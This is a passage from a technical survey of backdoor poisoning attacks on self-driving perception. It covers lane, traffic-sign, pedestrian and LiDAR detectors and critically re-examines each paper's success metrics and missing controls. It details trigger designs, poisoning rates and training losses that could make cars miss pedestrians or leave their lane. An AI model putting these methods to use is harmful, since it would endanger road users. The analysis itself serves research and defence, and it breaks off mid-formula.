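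The researchers collected pictures of mud, extracted the shades of brown, and wrote a program that draws irregular polygons and removes some of the points inside. Each poisoned image has 900 brown pixels scattered within a 100 × 100 pixel square at a random location. Because the shape and location vary, the network learns to respond to the presence of enough brown pixels. Mud on the road or dirt on the camera lens can then activate the backdoor from any angle.

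Random shapes do not solve the problem of weather, because rain or strong sun changes the colors themselves. Zhang and colleagues address this with meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Each task consists of a clean image $x$ and a mud pattern $t_e$ as it would look in some environment $e$, such as rain. A generator produces its own trigger $t_m$ for the image, and training minimizes

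$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\hat f(x+t_m)-\hat f(x+t_e)\rVert_2^2-\lambda\,\lVert\hat f(x+t_m)-\hat f(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat f$ is the part of a cleanly trained lane detector that extracts features from an image, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Reducing the first term gives the generated trigger the same effect on the detector's features as mud in that weather. The minus sign before the second rewards features that differ from those of the clean image. After four small adjustments on each task, the training procedure moves the generator's starting parameters toward the average result of a batch. Most of the poisoned images contain these generated triggers, and a few contain brown patterns under simulated weather.

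The two ideas solve separate problems. Without meta-learning, the attack's success rate under simulated weather fell by about five to ten percentage points, depending on the detector. Its success rate under changes of perspective barely moved on two detectors and rose slightly on the other two. When the researchers also replaced the shapeless mud with a brown square in a fixed place, the success rate under changes of perspective dropped to between 71% and 74% on all four detectors.

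### Four changes to the lane labels

Zhang and colleagues define four ways to alter the labels of a triggered image. A disappearance attack deletes every lane. A straightening attack extends the near part of each lane as a straight line, so the car would drive straight at a bend. A rotation attack rotates each lane around its near end by a fixed angle, 4.5° in their main comparison. An offset attack adds a fixed number of pixels, usually 60, to the horizontal coordinate of every point.

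A uniform shift of this kind is close to what a camera would record if the car had turned slightly. If the car had moved sideways, nearby points would shift much more than distant ones. Because the road looks narrower with distance, a 60-pixel shift covers more of it further up the image. The shift is a tenth of the lane's width where the lane looks 600 pixels wide, and the full width where it looks 60 pixels wide.

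Because the attacker now has an exact target, Zhang and colleagues reject the rotation angle, which rewards a large deviation whether or not it matches the intended one. They use an attack success rate based on TuSimple's accuracy score:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\sum_i C_i^*}{\sum_i S_i^*}.$$

Here $S_i^*$ is the number of lane points in the altered label of image $i$, and $C_i^*$ is the number of those points that the network places within 20 pixels of their altered position. The result is a share of points, so a rate of 80% could mean that the attack worked completely on four images out of five, or that every image had four-fifths of its points near the attacker's target.

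The researchers poisoned 10% of TuSimple's training images, more than three times the largest share Han and colleagues used. They compared BadLANE with three earlier triggers, including their own version of the two cones. The table shows the results for the offset attack on LaneATT. The changes in position, weather and other conditions are edits to the test images.

| Condition | Cones | BadLANE |
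|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94.18% | 94.43% |
| Different position | 55.30% | 86.52% |
| Different shape | 85.10% | 94.38% |
| Different viewpoint | 64.10% | 94.41% |
| Different size | 92.73% | 93.00% |
| Sunlight | 51.36% | 92.03% |
| Shadow | 52.41% | 94.07% |
| Rain | 78.55% | 93.78% |
| Snow | 60.29% | 92.42% |
| Average | 70.47% | 92.78% |

Han and colleagues wanted the backdoor to stay inactive unless the cones were in the right place, so a low score in a different position shows that their restriction works. The lower scores in sunlight and shadow, however, are a weakness, because even an attacker who placed the cones correctly would depend on the light.

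BadLANE's flexibility also risks exposing the backdoor early, which these figures do not measure. If brown patches of almost any shape can activate the backdoor, ordinary mud might do so during the developer's own test drives.

### Mud stickers on a model road

Zhang and colleagues then installed a poisoned LaneATT network in a Jetbot, a small robot car, and had the car drive along a straight stretch of an indoor model road at 1 km/h. They placed printed mud patterns the size of a letter sheet at random points on the road, or dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens. They counted a run as a successful attack if the car left its lane. They did 20 runs for each combination of trigger and condition, 180 in all.

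| Condition | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, daylight indoors | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down 30° | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

This closed-loop test has a clear definition of success and a control in which the same car drives the same road without mud. That makes it stronger evidence than the 2022 videos, although the vehicle is a slow robot and a sheet of that size is large for a model road.

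The control shows that the triggers made the car leave its lane, but not that poisoning was necessary, since Zhang and colleagues do not report how a cleanly trained network drove over the same stickers. This matters more for mud than for cones, because Sato and Chen could push clean lane detectors off course with specially computed patterns of dirt on the road, and a dirty lens hides part of the view from any detector. Han and colleagues used clean networks to rule out the possibility that the cones alone shifted the detected lane in their images, and the Jetbot trials need the same comparison.

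### Triggers painted in by a diffusion model

BadLANE's brown pixels look out of place in a photograph, and the attack positions them at random, often where they have little influence on the detector. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025, revised 2026) presents DBALD, an attack that addresses both problems. It calculates where to put the trigger, then paints a realistic cone or patch of mud there using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture.

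To find the position, the researchers first use a segmentation model to mark the road surface, which typically gives 100 to 400 candidate places. They then calculate how sensitive a clean detector is to each pixel,

$$M_{\text{grad}}(i,j)=\sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}}\right|,$$

where $x_{i,j,k}$ is the value of color channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $L$ is the detector's loss. A high value means that a small change at that pixel would alter the loss considerably. The choice of loss depends on the attack. To make lanes disappear, the researchers use the part of the loss that concerns whether a lane exists, and to shift or rotate lanes, the part that concerns where it runs. The trigger goes to the candidate patch with the highest total.

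The diffusion model then follows an instruction such as "Add a small traffic cone" within a masked area. It alternates between steps that may change only this area and steps that process the whole image, so the new object fits its surroundings. Two additional losses penalize changes to the lane markings and to the rest of the scene. Without them, the model sometimes deformed nearby lane lines or left vehicles incomplete. A detector of generated images flagged 59% of BadLANE's poisoned images from CULane, a dataset of city streets, and under 3% of DBALD's.

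Careful placement helps more for some attacks than for others. With mud triggers on CULane, it raised the success rate of the offset attack from 68.52% to 74.19% on LaneATT and from 69.37% to 76.86% on RESA, another segmentation network. For the disappearance attack on LaneATT, the gain was less than one percentage point. The method assumes that the attacker knows the victim's type of detector, which Han and colleagues did not require, but part of the benefit remains without that knowledge. Positions calculated for LaneATT gave a 71.49% success rate when the victim used RESA, somewhat better than random placement.

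The next table compares DBALD's average success rate with that of the best earlier attack in each test. DBALD's trigger is mud, and the poisoning rate is 10%. The averages cover disappearance and offset on both CULane and TuSimple, plus rotation on CULane.

| Detector | CULane, best earlier attack | CULane, DBALD | TuSimple, best earlier attack | TuSimple, DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 63.73% | 76.41% | 89.51% | 90.84% |
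| ADNet | 63.34% | 66.50% | 63.33% | 80.66% |
| SCNN | 67.07% | 70.74% | 92.76% | 93.54% |
| RESA | 69.07% | 73.39% | 92.29% | 95.43% |

DBALD has the highest average in every row. The paper's main reported improvement is 10.87 points, but the average gain over the strongest earlier attack in each test is about six. On TuSimple, most of that gain comes from a single detector, ADNet. On CULane, the best earlier attack was always the traffic-cone attack, even though Zhang and colleagues had found BadLANE far more effective. The two results are compatible because BadLANE's advantage appeared when positions and weather changed, and this comparison did not vary them systematically.

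In a separate test on CULane, the researchers sorted images by lighting. At night, cones outperformed mud by about three to four points on all four detectors, probably because a brown patch on dark asphalt is hard to see.

### What a failed attack scores

In Zhang and colleagues' full comparison of offset attacks, a detector that ignores the trigger altogether probably scores about 53%. With a white square as the trigger, PolyLaneNet scored between 52.60% and 52.91% in all nine conditions, including the one it was trained for. With a blended image, it scored between 53.00% and 53.14%. The other detectors scored almost the same wherever a trigger failed, and no figure in the table is below 50.83%. A backdoor that worked half the time would be unlikely to give such uniform results across different triggers, networks and weather. The 53% baseline is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues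 do not report the success rate of an unpoisoned network.

The published formula does not explain such a score. A detector that finds the true lanes exactly is 60 pixels away from every shifted point, three times the permitted distance, and should score zero. The cause may be how TuSimple stores its labels. For each lane, the dataset lists a horizontal position at a fixed series of image rows and enters −2 where the lane has no point. Sato and Chen define accuracy as the number of correct rows divided by all sampled rows. *Detecting Lane and Road Markings at A Distance with Perspective Transformer Layers* (2020) describes a re-evaluation that left out the empty rows, which suggests that the standard score includes them. Most empty rows stay empty when a lane is shifted sideways, so they would count as correct whether or not the attack worked. If 25 of a lane's 48 rows were empty, a detector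 unaffected by the trigger would score 52%.

This changes how the success rates should be read. Let $a$ be the reported rate, $f$ the score of an unaffected detector, and $c$ the detector's accuracy on clean images, roughly the most it could achieve against any label. The share of the possible effect that the attack achieves is then

$$\frac{a-f}{c-f}.$$

With $f=53\%$ and $c=95\%$, BadLANE's average of 92.78% on LaneATT becomes about 95%, and the cones' average of 70.47% becomes about 42%. The cones' 51.36% in sunlight becomes zero, so the attack lost all its strength there, not half as it appears from the raw number. The correction widens BadLANE's advantage over the cones, but it weakens the claim that BadLANE works well with little poison, because its 74.13% on LaneATT at a poisoning rate of 1% amounts to about half the possible effect.

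Other label changes also have a minimum score that a model can reach without a backdoor. In the straightening attack, every trigger scored between 93.16% and 93.32% on LaneATT, including those that failed elsewhere. Most highway lanes are already nearly straight, so the correct answer and the attacker's are almost the same, and the test can't show whether a backdoor works. In the rotation attack, turning a vertical line by 4.5° moves a point 250 pixels from the pivot by just under 20 pixels, so lane points within that distance count as successes even without a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues mention overlap between the malicious and normal predictions as a possible reason for the high scores in straightening and disappearance.

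Disappearance is the least ambiguous of the four. An altered label without lanes has no points to match, so the usual formula can't apply, and DBALD instead counts the share of lanes that vanish. The weakest trigger in Zhang and colleagues' disappearance tests scored 5.25%, against 91% to 97% for BadLANE.

The TuSimple metric was criticized as lenient before anyone used it to measure attacks. *PolyLaneNet* (2020) calls it too permissive, and *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020), which introduced LaneATT, makes the same criticism and notes that results on the dataset are close to saturation. The credit given for empty rows matters little when comparing good detectors, because they all receive it, but under attack it can give a detector that fails completely a score above 50%.

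### What the 57% on real roads means

DBALD also tested its trigger outdoors on four closed roads, photographing two types of cone by day and night in different positions. In the offset attack, a poisoned LaneATT network scored 57% on 100 of these images and 62% on 50 real images with mud. These are open-loop results. If DBALD applied its usual formula for offset attacks, the 57% is also a share of lane points, not of photographs.

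The figure is so close to 53% that the cones may have had no effect. The limit on TuSimple may not apply to other images, though. *Eigenlanes* (2022) describes the usual scoring on CULane, which treats each lane as a stripe 30 pixels wide and counts it as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. DBALD's researchers instead used TuSimple's 20-pixel rule on CULane. Under that rule, the weakest earlier triggers scored about 47% in the offset attack on LaneATT. In another test, DBALD's own mud trigger scored 74.19% when it covered 40 × 40 pixels and 32.15% when it covered 10 × 10. If the smallest trigger had little effect, an unaffected LaneATT scores at most about 32% on CULane.

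The outdoor result of 57% could reflect a small or a large effect, depending on which of these levels is closer to the truth. If an unaffected detector scores 53% on the photographs and the ceiling is 95%, as on TuSimple, 57% is about a tenth of the possible effect. If it scores 32% and the ceiling is 75%, as on CULane, 57% is well over half. The researchers also edited the photographs to simulate rain, blur and partly hidden triggers, and the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. This suggests that an unaffected detector might score below 53% on these roads, unless the edits also made the tested detector worse at finding lanes in general.

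Two comparisons would settle whether DBALD's trigger works outdoors. The first is to run the poisoned network on the same roads without cones and score its output against the same shifted lanes. The second is to run a cleanly trained network on the roads with cones. The published results include neither, so they are weak evidence that it does, even though the paper's pictures show individual detected lanes that shifted as intended.

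Even a corrected success rate would not measure how far a car would stray. Sato and Chen simulated one second of a car steering by its detected lanes and recorded its greatest distance from the lane center. When computed road patterns were used to attack the detectors, the car drifted 0.38 meters with PolyLaneNet, which had 59% accuracy, and 0.48 meters with SCNN, which had 68%. For individual detectors, the correlation between accuracy and drift ranged from −0.27 to 0.08. Accuracy weights every lane in view equally, but steering depends mainly on the two lines beside the car and on their nearest points. A backdoor that moved only those points could be more dangerous than one with a much higher success rate.

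## Stickers, lasers and everyday objects that mislead sign and object detectors

A traffic-sign recognizer's output is either right or wrong, so its errors are easier to count than a lane detector's. Researchers have also tried a wider range of triggers on signs, pedestrians and other objects, including sticky notes, laser pointers, clothing and a basketball. In all of these experiments, the attacker either poisons the training files or controls the training software. Real objects and light are used mostly in testing.

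### A sticky note on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper to which NIST traces backdoor poisoning, includes an experiment on road signs. The experiment used Faster R-CNN, a network that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. Its training data was 8,612 images of US roads, with the signs sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The attacker in the paper's scenario is a contractor who trains the network for a client and may change anything about the training, but in this experiment the attacker only added edited images.

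BadNets added a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower to the lower part of signs in the training images, at about the size of a sticky note, and relabeled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The existing labels gave each sign's position and size but not its angle, so the stickers could not be tilted to match.

| | Clean network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
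| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy on all signs without stickers | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on speed-limit signs without stickers | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |

Overall accuracy would pass most checks, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell by 4 to 12 points. A developer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop.

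Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labeled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. That figure is the network's own score for a single image, so it doesn't measure how often the trigger works. They also don't report how a clean network classified the same photograph. The result shows that a real note can activate a backdoor learned from pasted squares, though this was tested at only one distance and in one light.

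### Laser spots

A sticker must be in place before the car arrives, and anyone can find it afterwards. *LASERGUIDER* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sticker with a spot from a laser pointer, which the attacker can switch on from a distance. The camera records a small, bright patch of one color on the sign. The patch's size depends on the pointer's focus and distance, and strong daylight makes it look more transparent.

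The attack targets a ResNet-34 classifier trained to sort cropped pictures of Chinese signs into 66 categories. Xu and colleagues copied 806 of the 16,130 training images (5%), drew a laser spot on each copy and labeled it "stop and yield". They used real lasers only for the test dataset, LaserMark. One person pointed a red, green or blue laser at a real sign from more than 30 meters away, while another photographed the sign with a phone from five to 30 meters away. This produced 676 pictures. The attack success rate is the share of these pictures that the network classifies as "stop and yield", excluding signs that really have that meaning.

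The rate was below 40% for every color with the first version of the drawn spots. After the researchers adjusted the spots' position, size, opacity and central brightness, it reached 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed around 96%, compared with 96.8% for a clean network. The clean network classified none of the laser pictures as "stop and yield", so the poisoning caused the effect. Many physical tests in this field lack this comparison with a clean network.

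The final rates are probably somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues chose the settings on the same photographs they used to report the results. For each color, they tried about 34 settings and kept the best at each step. With roughly 220 photographs per color, chance shifts a rate by two or three points, so selection can't explain a gain of more than 50 points. But the chosen settings may suit these signs, this phone and these three pointers better than other signs, phones and pointers. The settings also worked on three other networks, with rates from 70.7% to 99.5% on the same photographs.

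Drawn spots worked better in training than real ones. The success rate fell when the researchers replaced between 10 and 50 of the drawn images with photographs of laser spots. They suggest this is because a program can cover a wider range of appearances than a photographer can. If so, an attacker limited to scene poisoning would be at a disadvantage, because their training images contain only what the victim's cameras recorded.

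Some spots failed because they were too bright or too dim. An overexposed blue spot looked like the slanted arrow on a "motor vehicle lane" sign, and the network classified the image as that sign. The researchers also used still images, which they cropped so that the sign filled most of the frame. On a road, the attacker would have to hold the spot on the sign while a car approached, and the car's software would have to find the sign before classifying it.

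### Ink that appears under ultraviolet light

*FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses fluorescent ink that is transparent in ordinary light but glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. A sign marked with the ink therefore looks normal to a camera until someone switches on the lamp and a green patch appears.

A program makes each poisoned image by drawing a random four-sided shape over about 5% of the picture, filling it with shades of green taken from photographs of real glowing ink, and blending it faintly into the image. It then changes the image's label. Wu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images in three traffic-sign datasets, trained four networks on each dataset, and compared their attack with six digital ones. The table gives each attack's success rate, averaged over the four networks.

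| Attack | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRBAT | 97.08% | 96.96% | 97.57% |
| SIG | 99.83% | 98.01% | 93.73% |
| Blended | 96.28% | 98.07% | 97.07% |
| BppAttack | 97.84% | 93.00% | 87.25% |
| COMBAT | 89.99% | 95.19% | 94.93% |
| BadNets | 90.65% | 71.34% | 87.76% |
| FTrojan | 50.26% | 20.93% | 51.54% |

FRBAT averages 97.20% across the three datasets, SIG 97.19% and Blended 97.14%, so on edited images the green patch has no real advantage over the best older triggers. But a person can produce the patch on a street, whereas a faint pattern spread over a whole image requires access to the car's data.

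Wu and colleagues compare the ink with seven physical attacks, showing pictures of a sticker, traffic cones, reflective tape, mud, an adversarial patch, a laser beam and an infrared light. They argue that the first five remain visible before and after the attack. For the laser and the infrared light, a table lists properties such as whether the equipment needs focusing. Four of the seven (the tape, the patch, the laser beam and the infrared light) are adversarial attacks on ordinary networks, not backdoors. The comparison supports a claim about concealment, but it includes no success rates, so it can't show that the ink works more often.

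In a small road test, the researchers mounted a sign on a tripod on a closed road and varied the distance from one to four meters and the angle by up to 25 degrees to either side. By day, the attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials at one and two meters. At three and four meters the pattern was no longer clearly visible, and they report no success rate. At night the attack still worked at four meters, with success rates between 50% and 100% depending on the angle. Every reported rate is a multiple of 10%, so each probably comes from about ten trials.

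Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to the ultraviolet beam spreading and weakening with distance. By their account, the attacker's lamp has to be within about two meters of the sign in daylight, and a person standing there with a lamp may be easier to notice than a sticker.

The attack's success also depends on the poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, the attack on a ResNet-18 succeeded 91.08% of the time on the German signs but only 8.82% of the time on the much smaller Belgian set. At 2%, the paper reports a success rate of 19.18% on the Belgian signs, with a clean accuracy of 97.63%. The same pair of numbers appears in a separate test of trigger size, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

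Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined fluorescent ink with an ultraviolet lamp in *FIGhost* before FRBAT, although Wu and colleagues call FRBAT the first backdoor attack with a conditionally visible trigger. The *FIGhost* trigger is a red heart on the upper half of the sign, a shape Yuan, Xu and colleagues chose after scoring real graffiti for how common and unobtrusive it was. The attacker trains the network and uploads it for others to use, which gives more control than supplying a dataset. They also attacked object detectors, which can make errors other than misreading a sign.

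### How box labels are poisoned

Where a classifier gives one answer, an object detector returns a list of boxes for the whole scene, each with four coordinates, a class and a confidence score. The network first produces many candidate boxes. The software drops those with low confidence, then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box in each group of heavily overlapping ones. The usual measure of overlap between boxes $A$ and $B$ is intersection over union,

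$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}.$$

Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If one moves sideways by a third of its width, the IoU drops to 0.5, the most common threshold for counting an object as found.

The training labels list a class and four coordinates for every object in the image, and an attacker can edit them in three ways. Deleting the entry for an object that carries the trigger teaches the network to treat such objects as background. Adding an entry where there is only a trigger teaches it to detect an object that isn't there. Changing the class but leaving the box in place teaches it to misclassify the object. FIGhost includes all three. To create a phantom stop sign, Yuan and colleagues painted over a sign in white, added the heart and labeled the blank surface "STOP".

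Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that vanishing is a special case of misreading. Most detectors either have an explicit background class or treat a box with low scores in every class as background, so a pedestrian vanishes when the network classifies them as background.

An attacker may not need to touch the images at all. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, use a spatial relationship between two ordinary objects as the trigger, in this case a person holding an umbrella overhead. Box labels already contain the information needed to find such scenes. If the person's box runs from $x_p^{\min}$ to $x_p^{\max}$ with its top edge at $y_p^{\min}$, and $u$ marks the umbrella's box, the conditions are

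$$x_u^{\min}<x_p^{\min},\qquad x_p^{\max}<x_u^{\max},\qquad y_u^{\min}<y_p^{\min}<y_u^{\max}.$$

The umbrella must extend past the person on both sides, and the top of the person's head must fall within the umbrella's height. Of the 118,287 training photographs of everyday scenes in COCO, 1,779 (1.5%) show a person and umbrella that meet these conditions. Zhao and colleagues relabeled these people as stop signs or deleted their labels. They tested the poisoned detectors on nine phone videos, with 17,100 frames in total, filmed in varied light. Distances reached 17 meters in the videos used to test distance. They report success rates above 95%.

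A company that only annotates images could carry out this attack, whereas the cone attack on lane detectors also requires new pictures. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the trigger occurs naturally, so on the road the backdoor would activate whenever it rained. About 75 of the 5,000 photographs in COCO's validation set should also contain the trigger, if it is equally common there. That is too few to change an average score much, but a developer who looked through the missed pedestrians could spot the pattern.

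### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

The first real-world test of vanishing used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear that cost about $3.50 online. For *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in shirts of other colors. They drew a box around every person in the frames except the one in blue, then added about 500 of these images to a standard training set, where they made up about 3% of the total. The images are unedited recordings of a real trigger, but the attack still counts as file poisoning because labels were left out. Ma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that ignores everyone in a particular company's uniform.

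The tests used 19 phone videos with about 11,800 frames, filmed in rooms, in a corridor, outdoors, at the entrance to an underground parking garage and in crowds. The attack succeeds in a frame if no predicted box overlaps the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5. In the main set of 17 videos, the average success rate was about 98% for YOLOv3 and 99% for CenterNet, both of which predict boxes and classes in a single step. The detectors' accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

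The videos also include checks on what the networks had learned. The networks still detected people wearing the same shirt in red, black or other colors, and they detected the wearer of the blue shirt when the bear was out of sight. In one video the wearer walked away from the camera and the attack never worked, so Ma and colleagues left that video out of the average. Leaving it out is reasonable for measuring the trigger, but cars often approach pedestrians from behind.

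At 60 frames per second, neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the 11,800 frames amount to only 19 trials of about ten seconds each. The high averages also depend on a second round of poisoning. YOLOv3's average on the same videos rose from 85.88% with the original images to 97.88% after the researchers added 50 images taken in poor light or at a greater distance, the conditions in which the first version had been weakest.

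The attack mostly failed against Faster R-CNN. With poisoned data alone, its average success rate was 14.26%, although it exceeded 80% in two of the garage videos. Gu and colleagues had made the same kind of detector misread more than 90% of stop signs. The difference comes from how the detector learns. For each image, the part of Faster R-CNN that proposes regions trains on a sample of 256 candidates. It always includes a region for every labeled object, but picks background regions at random from a much larger number. The network therefore trains on a sign with a changed class every time, but the sample usually misses a person with no label, because that person counts as background.

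To overcome this, Ma and colleagues changed the training procedure so that it always used the region around the shirt as an example of background. They also added a loss that made the network's features for the wearer resemble those for a gray rectangle. These changes raised the average success rate to 94%, but an attacker who only supplies data could not make them.

The same team's *TransCAB* adapts the T-shirt attack to labels that look correct. The 2022 paper comes with a public dataset of about 11,350 frames. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tested a pattern printed on a T-shirt and measured how much poisoned data such an attack needs. The attack succeeded 57.5% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, 78.3% with 2%, 85.0% with 5% and only 90.0% with half.

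### Flooding or blinding a detector

The umbrella and T-shirt attacks affect only the people who are part of the trigger. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents two attacks in which a single trigger anywhere in view disrupts detection across the whole image. SPONGE floods the output with false boxes, and BLINDING makes the detector miss real objects. Both leave the labels unchanged and work through the training loss, so the attacker must control training, for instance as a cloud service or the publisher of a pretrained model.

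On images with the trigger, SPONGE's loss rewards the network for treating every region as an object. A second term should raise the boxes' confidence so that they survive the first filter. (As printed, its formula would lower their confidence, so a sign is probably wrong.) The third term penalizes large boxes:

$$L_{\text{box}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{b\in S}\left(\frac{w_b\,h_b}{A}\right)^2,$$

where $S$ is the set of candidate boxes, $w_b$ and $h_b$ are a box's width and height, and $A$ is the area of the image. Small boxes overlap less, so non-maximum suppression discards fewer of them. It also takes longer, because in the worst case it compares every pair. A hundred boxes make 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 boxes make about 50 million.

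BLINDING reverses the first term, so every region counts as background. It also spreads each box's probability over all the classes, leaving no class with enough confidence to pass the filter.

Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On COCO, a YOLOv5 network with the SPONGE backdoor scored 34.5 on ordinary images and 2.1 on images with the trigger. With BLINDING, the scores were 34.1 and 8.5. A clean network scored 32.6 on the triggered images, so the trigger itself hides very little. SPONGE also increased the processing time per image on a fast graphics card from 5.1 to 114.3 milliseconds. At that speed the network processes fewer than nine images a second, too few for a driving system that receives 30.

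### Printed patterns and a real ball

Those results come from edited images. For a physical test, Zhang, Hu and colleagues filmed printed triggers from five angles and at five distances between one and five meters, and compared them with a real basketball. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, though the paper does not define success for a single frame.

| Camera position | Printed chessboard | Printed basketball | Real basketball |
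|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Steepest angles, average of both sides | 16% | 15% | 59% |
| Nearest | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Second nearest | 83% | 90% | 96% |
| Middle distance | 32% | 40% | 98% |
| Second farthest | 5% | 5% | 87% |
| Farthest | 0% | 0% | 41% |

The printed triggers fail because the network has learned one fixed pattern, which always faced the camera and filled the same share of the training image. A flat print appears about a quarter of its full width when seen from 15 degrees off its surface. At five meters it looks a fifth as wide as at one meter, and the details that identified it have blurred.

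For the real ball, the researchers changed the training images by having a diffusion model paint a slightly different basketball into each scene, using a picture of a basketball as a reference. Because the exact pixels never repeat, the network has to rely on features the balls share, such as their color, seams and round shape, which a real ball also has. The success rate, averaged over the five positions in each test, was 76% across angles and 75% across distances, compared with 48% and 38% for the printed basketball.

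Varied training is probably only part of the reason. A ball, unlike a print, has the same round outline from every side, and the experiment changed the training images and the test object together. Testing a printed ball on the network trained with varied images would separate the two effects. The distances are also short for driving, since a car at 50 km/h covers five meters in less than 0.4 seconds.

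*DETOUR* (2026) applies the same principle to a mug. Its training images show the mug from several viewpoints, at many sizes and in many places, so that the trigger doesn't depend on where the camera is.

### When the detector reports both answers

Attacks that make a detector misread signs can seem more effective than they are, because a detector can return several boxes for one object. Earlier studies counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's class appeared. Dunnett and colleagues also counted how often the true class was still detected. They repeated BadDet, a 2022 attack that changes class labels, with a blue square as the trigger, and tested it on photographs of real signs with a blue square on them. Faster R-CNN output the attacker's class for 94% of the signs and the correct class for 99%. Nearly every attack that counted as successful under the earlier measure had therefore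 produced two contradictory boxes, and a car's reaction would depend on how its planner resolved them.

They argue that mAP is a poor measure of vanishing attacks, because duplicate or badly placed boxes lower it even when the detector has found every object. They instead measure the share of signs with the trigger for which the detector returns no box of the correct class with an IoU of at least 0.5. The next table compares poisoning the data alone, in which the attacker deletes the signs' boxes, with BadDet+, which also changes the training loss.

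| Detector | Data only, edited images | Data only, real signs | BadDet+, edited images | BadDet+, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 93% | 66% |

Both methods did worse with every detector on photographs of real signs, by up to 44 points. Deleting labels had almost no effect on Faster R-CNN, as in the T-shirt result.

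BadDet+ adds a penalty for each predicted box that overlaps an object with the trigger,

$$-\log\big[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\big],$$

where $z$ is the network's score for the true class, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ is the function that converts a score into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is close to zero when $z$ is far below the threshold. It is 0.7 at the threshold and about 5 when $z$ is five units above it, so training pushes the true class out. Half of the training images carried the trigger in most of these experiments. This kind of attack is open to whoever trains the network, but not to a company that sells or labels data.

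Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone are unreliable for planting backdoors in detectors, though Ma and colleagues used only poisoned data to hide people from YOLOv3 in almost every frame. The size of the trigger probably explains much of the difference. Ma and colleagues used a T-shirt, which covers a large part of the person. The blue square in Dunnett and colleagues' training images was a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side, or about 1% of the area of a square bounding box. Ma and colleagues also had to hide only one class of object, whereas Dunnett and colleagues tried to make any kind of sign disappear.

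## Objects and coatings that hide vehicles from LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor measures only distance and the strength of the returning light, so a cartoon on a T-shirt or the yellow of a sticky note has little effect on a LiDAR detector. An attacker instead needs a trigger with a distinctive shape or an unusual reflection. Researchers have tried a cargo bag, an exercise ball and a painted metal plate. When a car carries one of these, a poisoned detector may miss the car or draw a bounding box that is far too small.

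### What the detector receives

The detector uses the positions and brightness of the points in a scan to produce a three-dimensional box for each object, giving its location, size and heading. Most networks first sort the points into a grid. VoxelNet and SECOND use small cubes, PointPillars uses vertical columns, and PIXOR uses a top-down map of the scene.

Anyone with access to a scan file can add points to it, but a real object may return different points. If a sensor's beams are 0.2° apart, neighboring points on a surface facing the sensor are 3.5 cm apart at 10 meters and 14 cm apart at 40 meters. A plate 20 cm wide therefore gets about six points across at 10 meters and one or two at 40 meters. If an attacker pasted the same cluster of points into every scan, it would match the real plate at only one distance.

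A surface's brightness to the sensor depends on its material and angle. Polished metal acts like a mirror, so it looks very bright when it faces the sensor squarely and almost vanishes when tilted, because it reflects the light away from the sensor. Matte white paint scatters light in all directions, so some of it reaches the sensor from almost any angle.

### A bag on the roof

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) published the first study of these backdoors, *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. In their scenario, the attacker supplies part of the victim's training data, for instance by sharing and annotating recordings from their own self-driving car. The attacker also knows the design of the victim's network and can train a similar one, called a surrogate. The attacker wants the detector to miss a car that carries the trigger, so that the vehicle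 behind runs into it.

Moving the existing points would mean reshaping the car, so the attack adds the points of an extra object. The researchers generated these points by simulating laser rays that hit the object from the sensor's direction. They put the object on the roof, where it is close to the car and nothing blocks the view of it. To find the best spot, they solved

$$\max_{\tau_c}\sum_{x\in S_t} D\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(\tau_c,v_c)<\epsilon.$$

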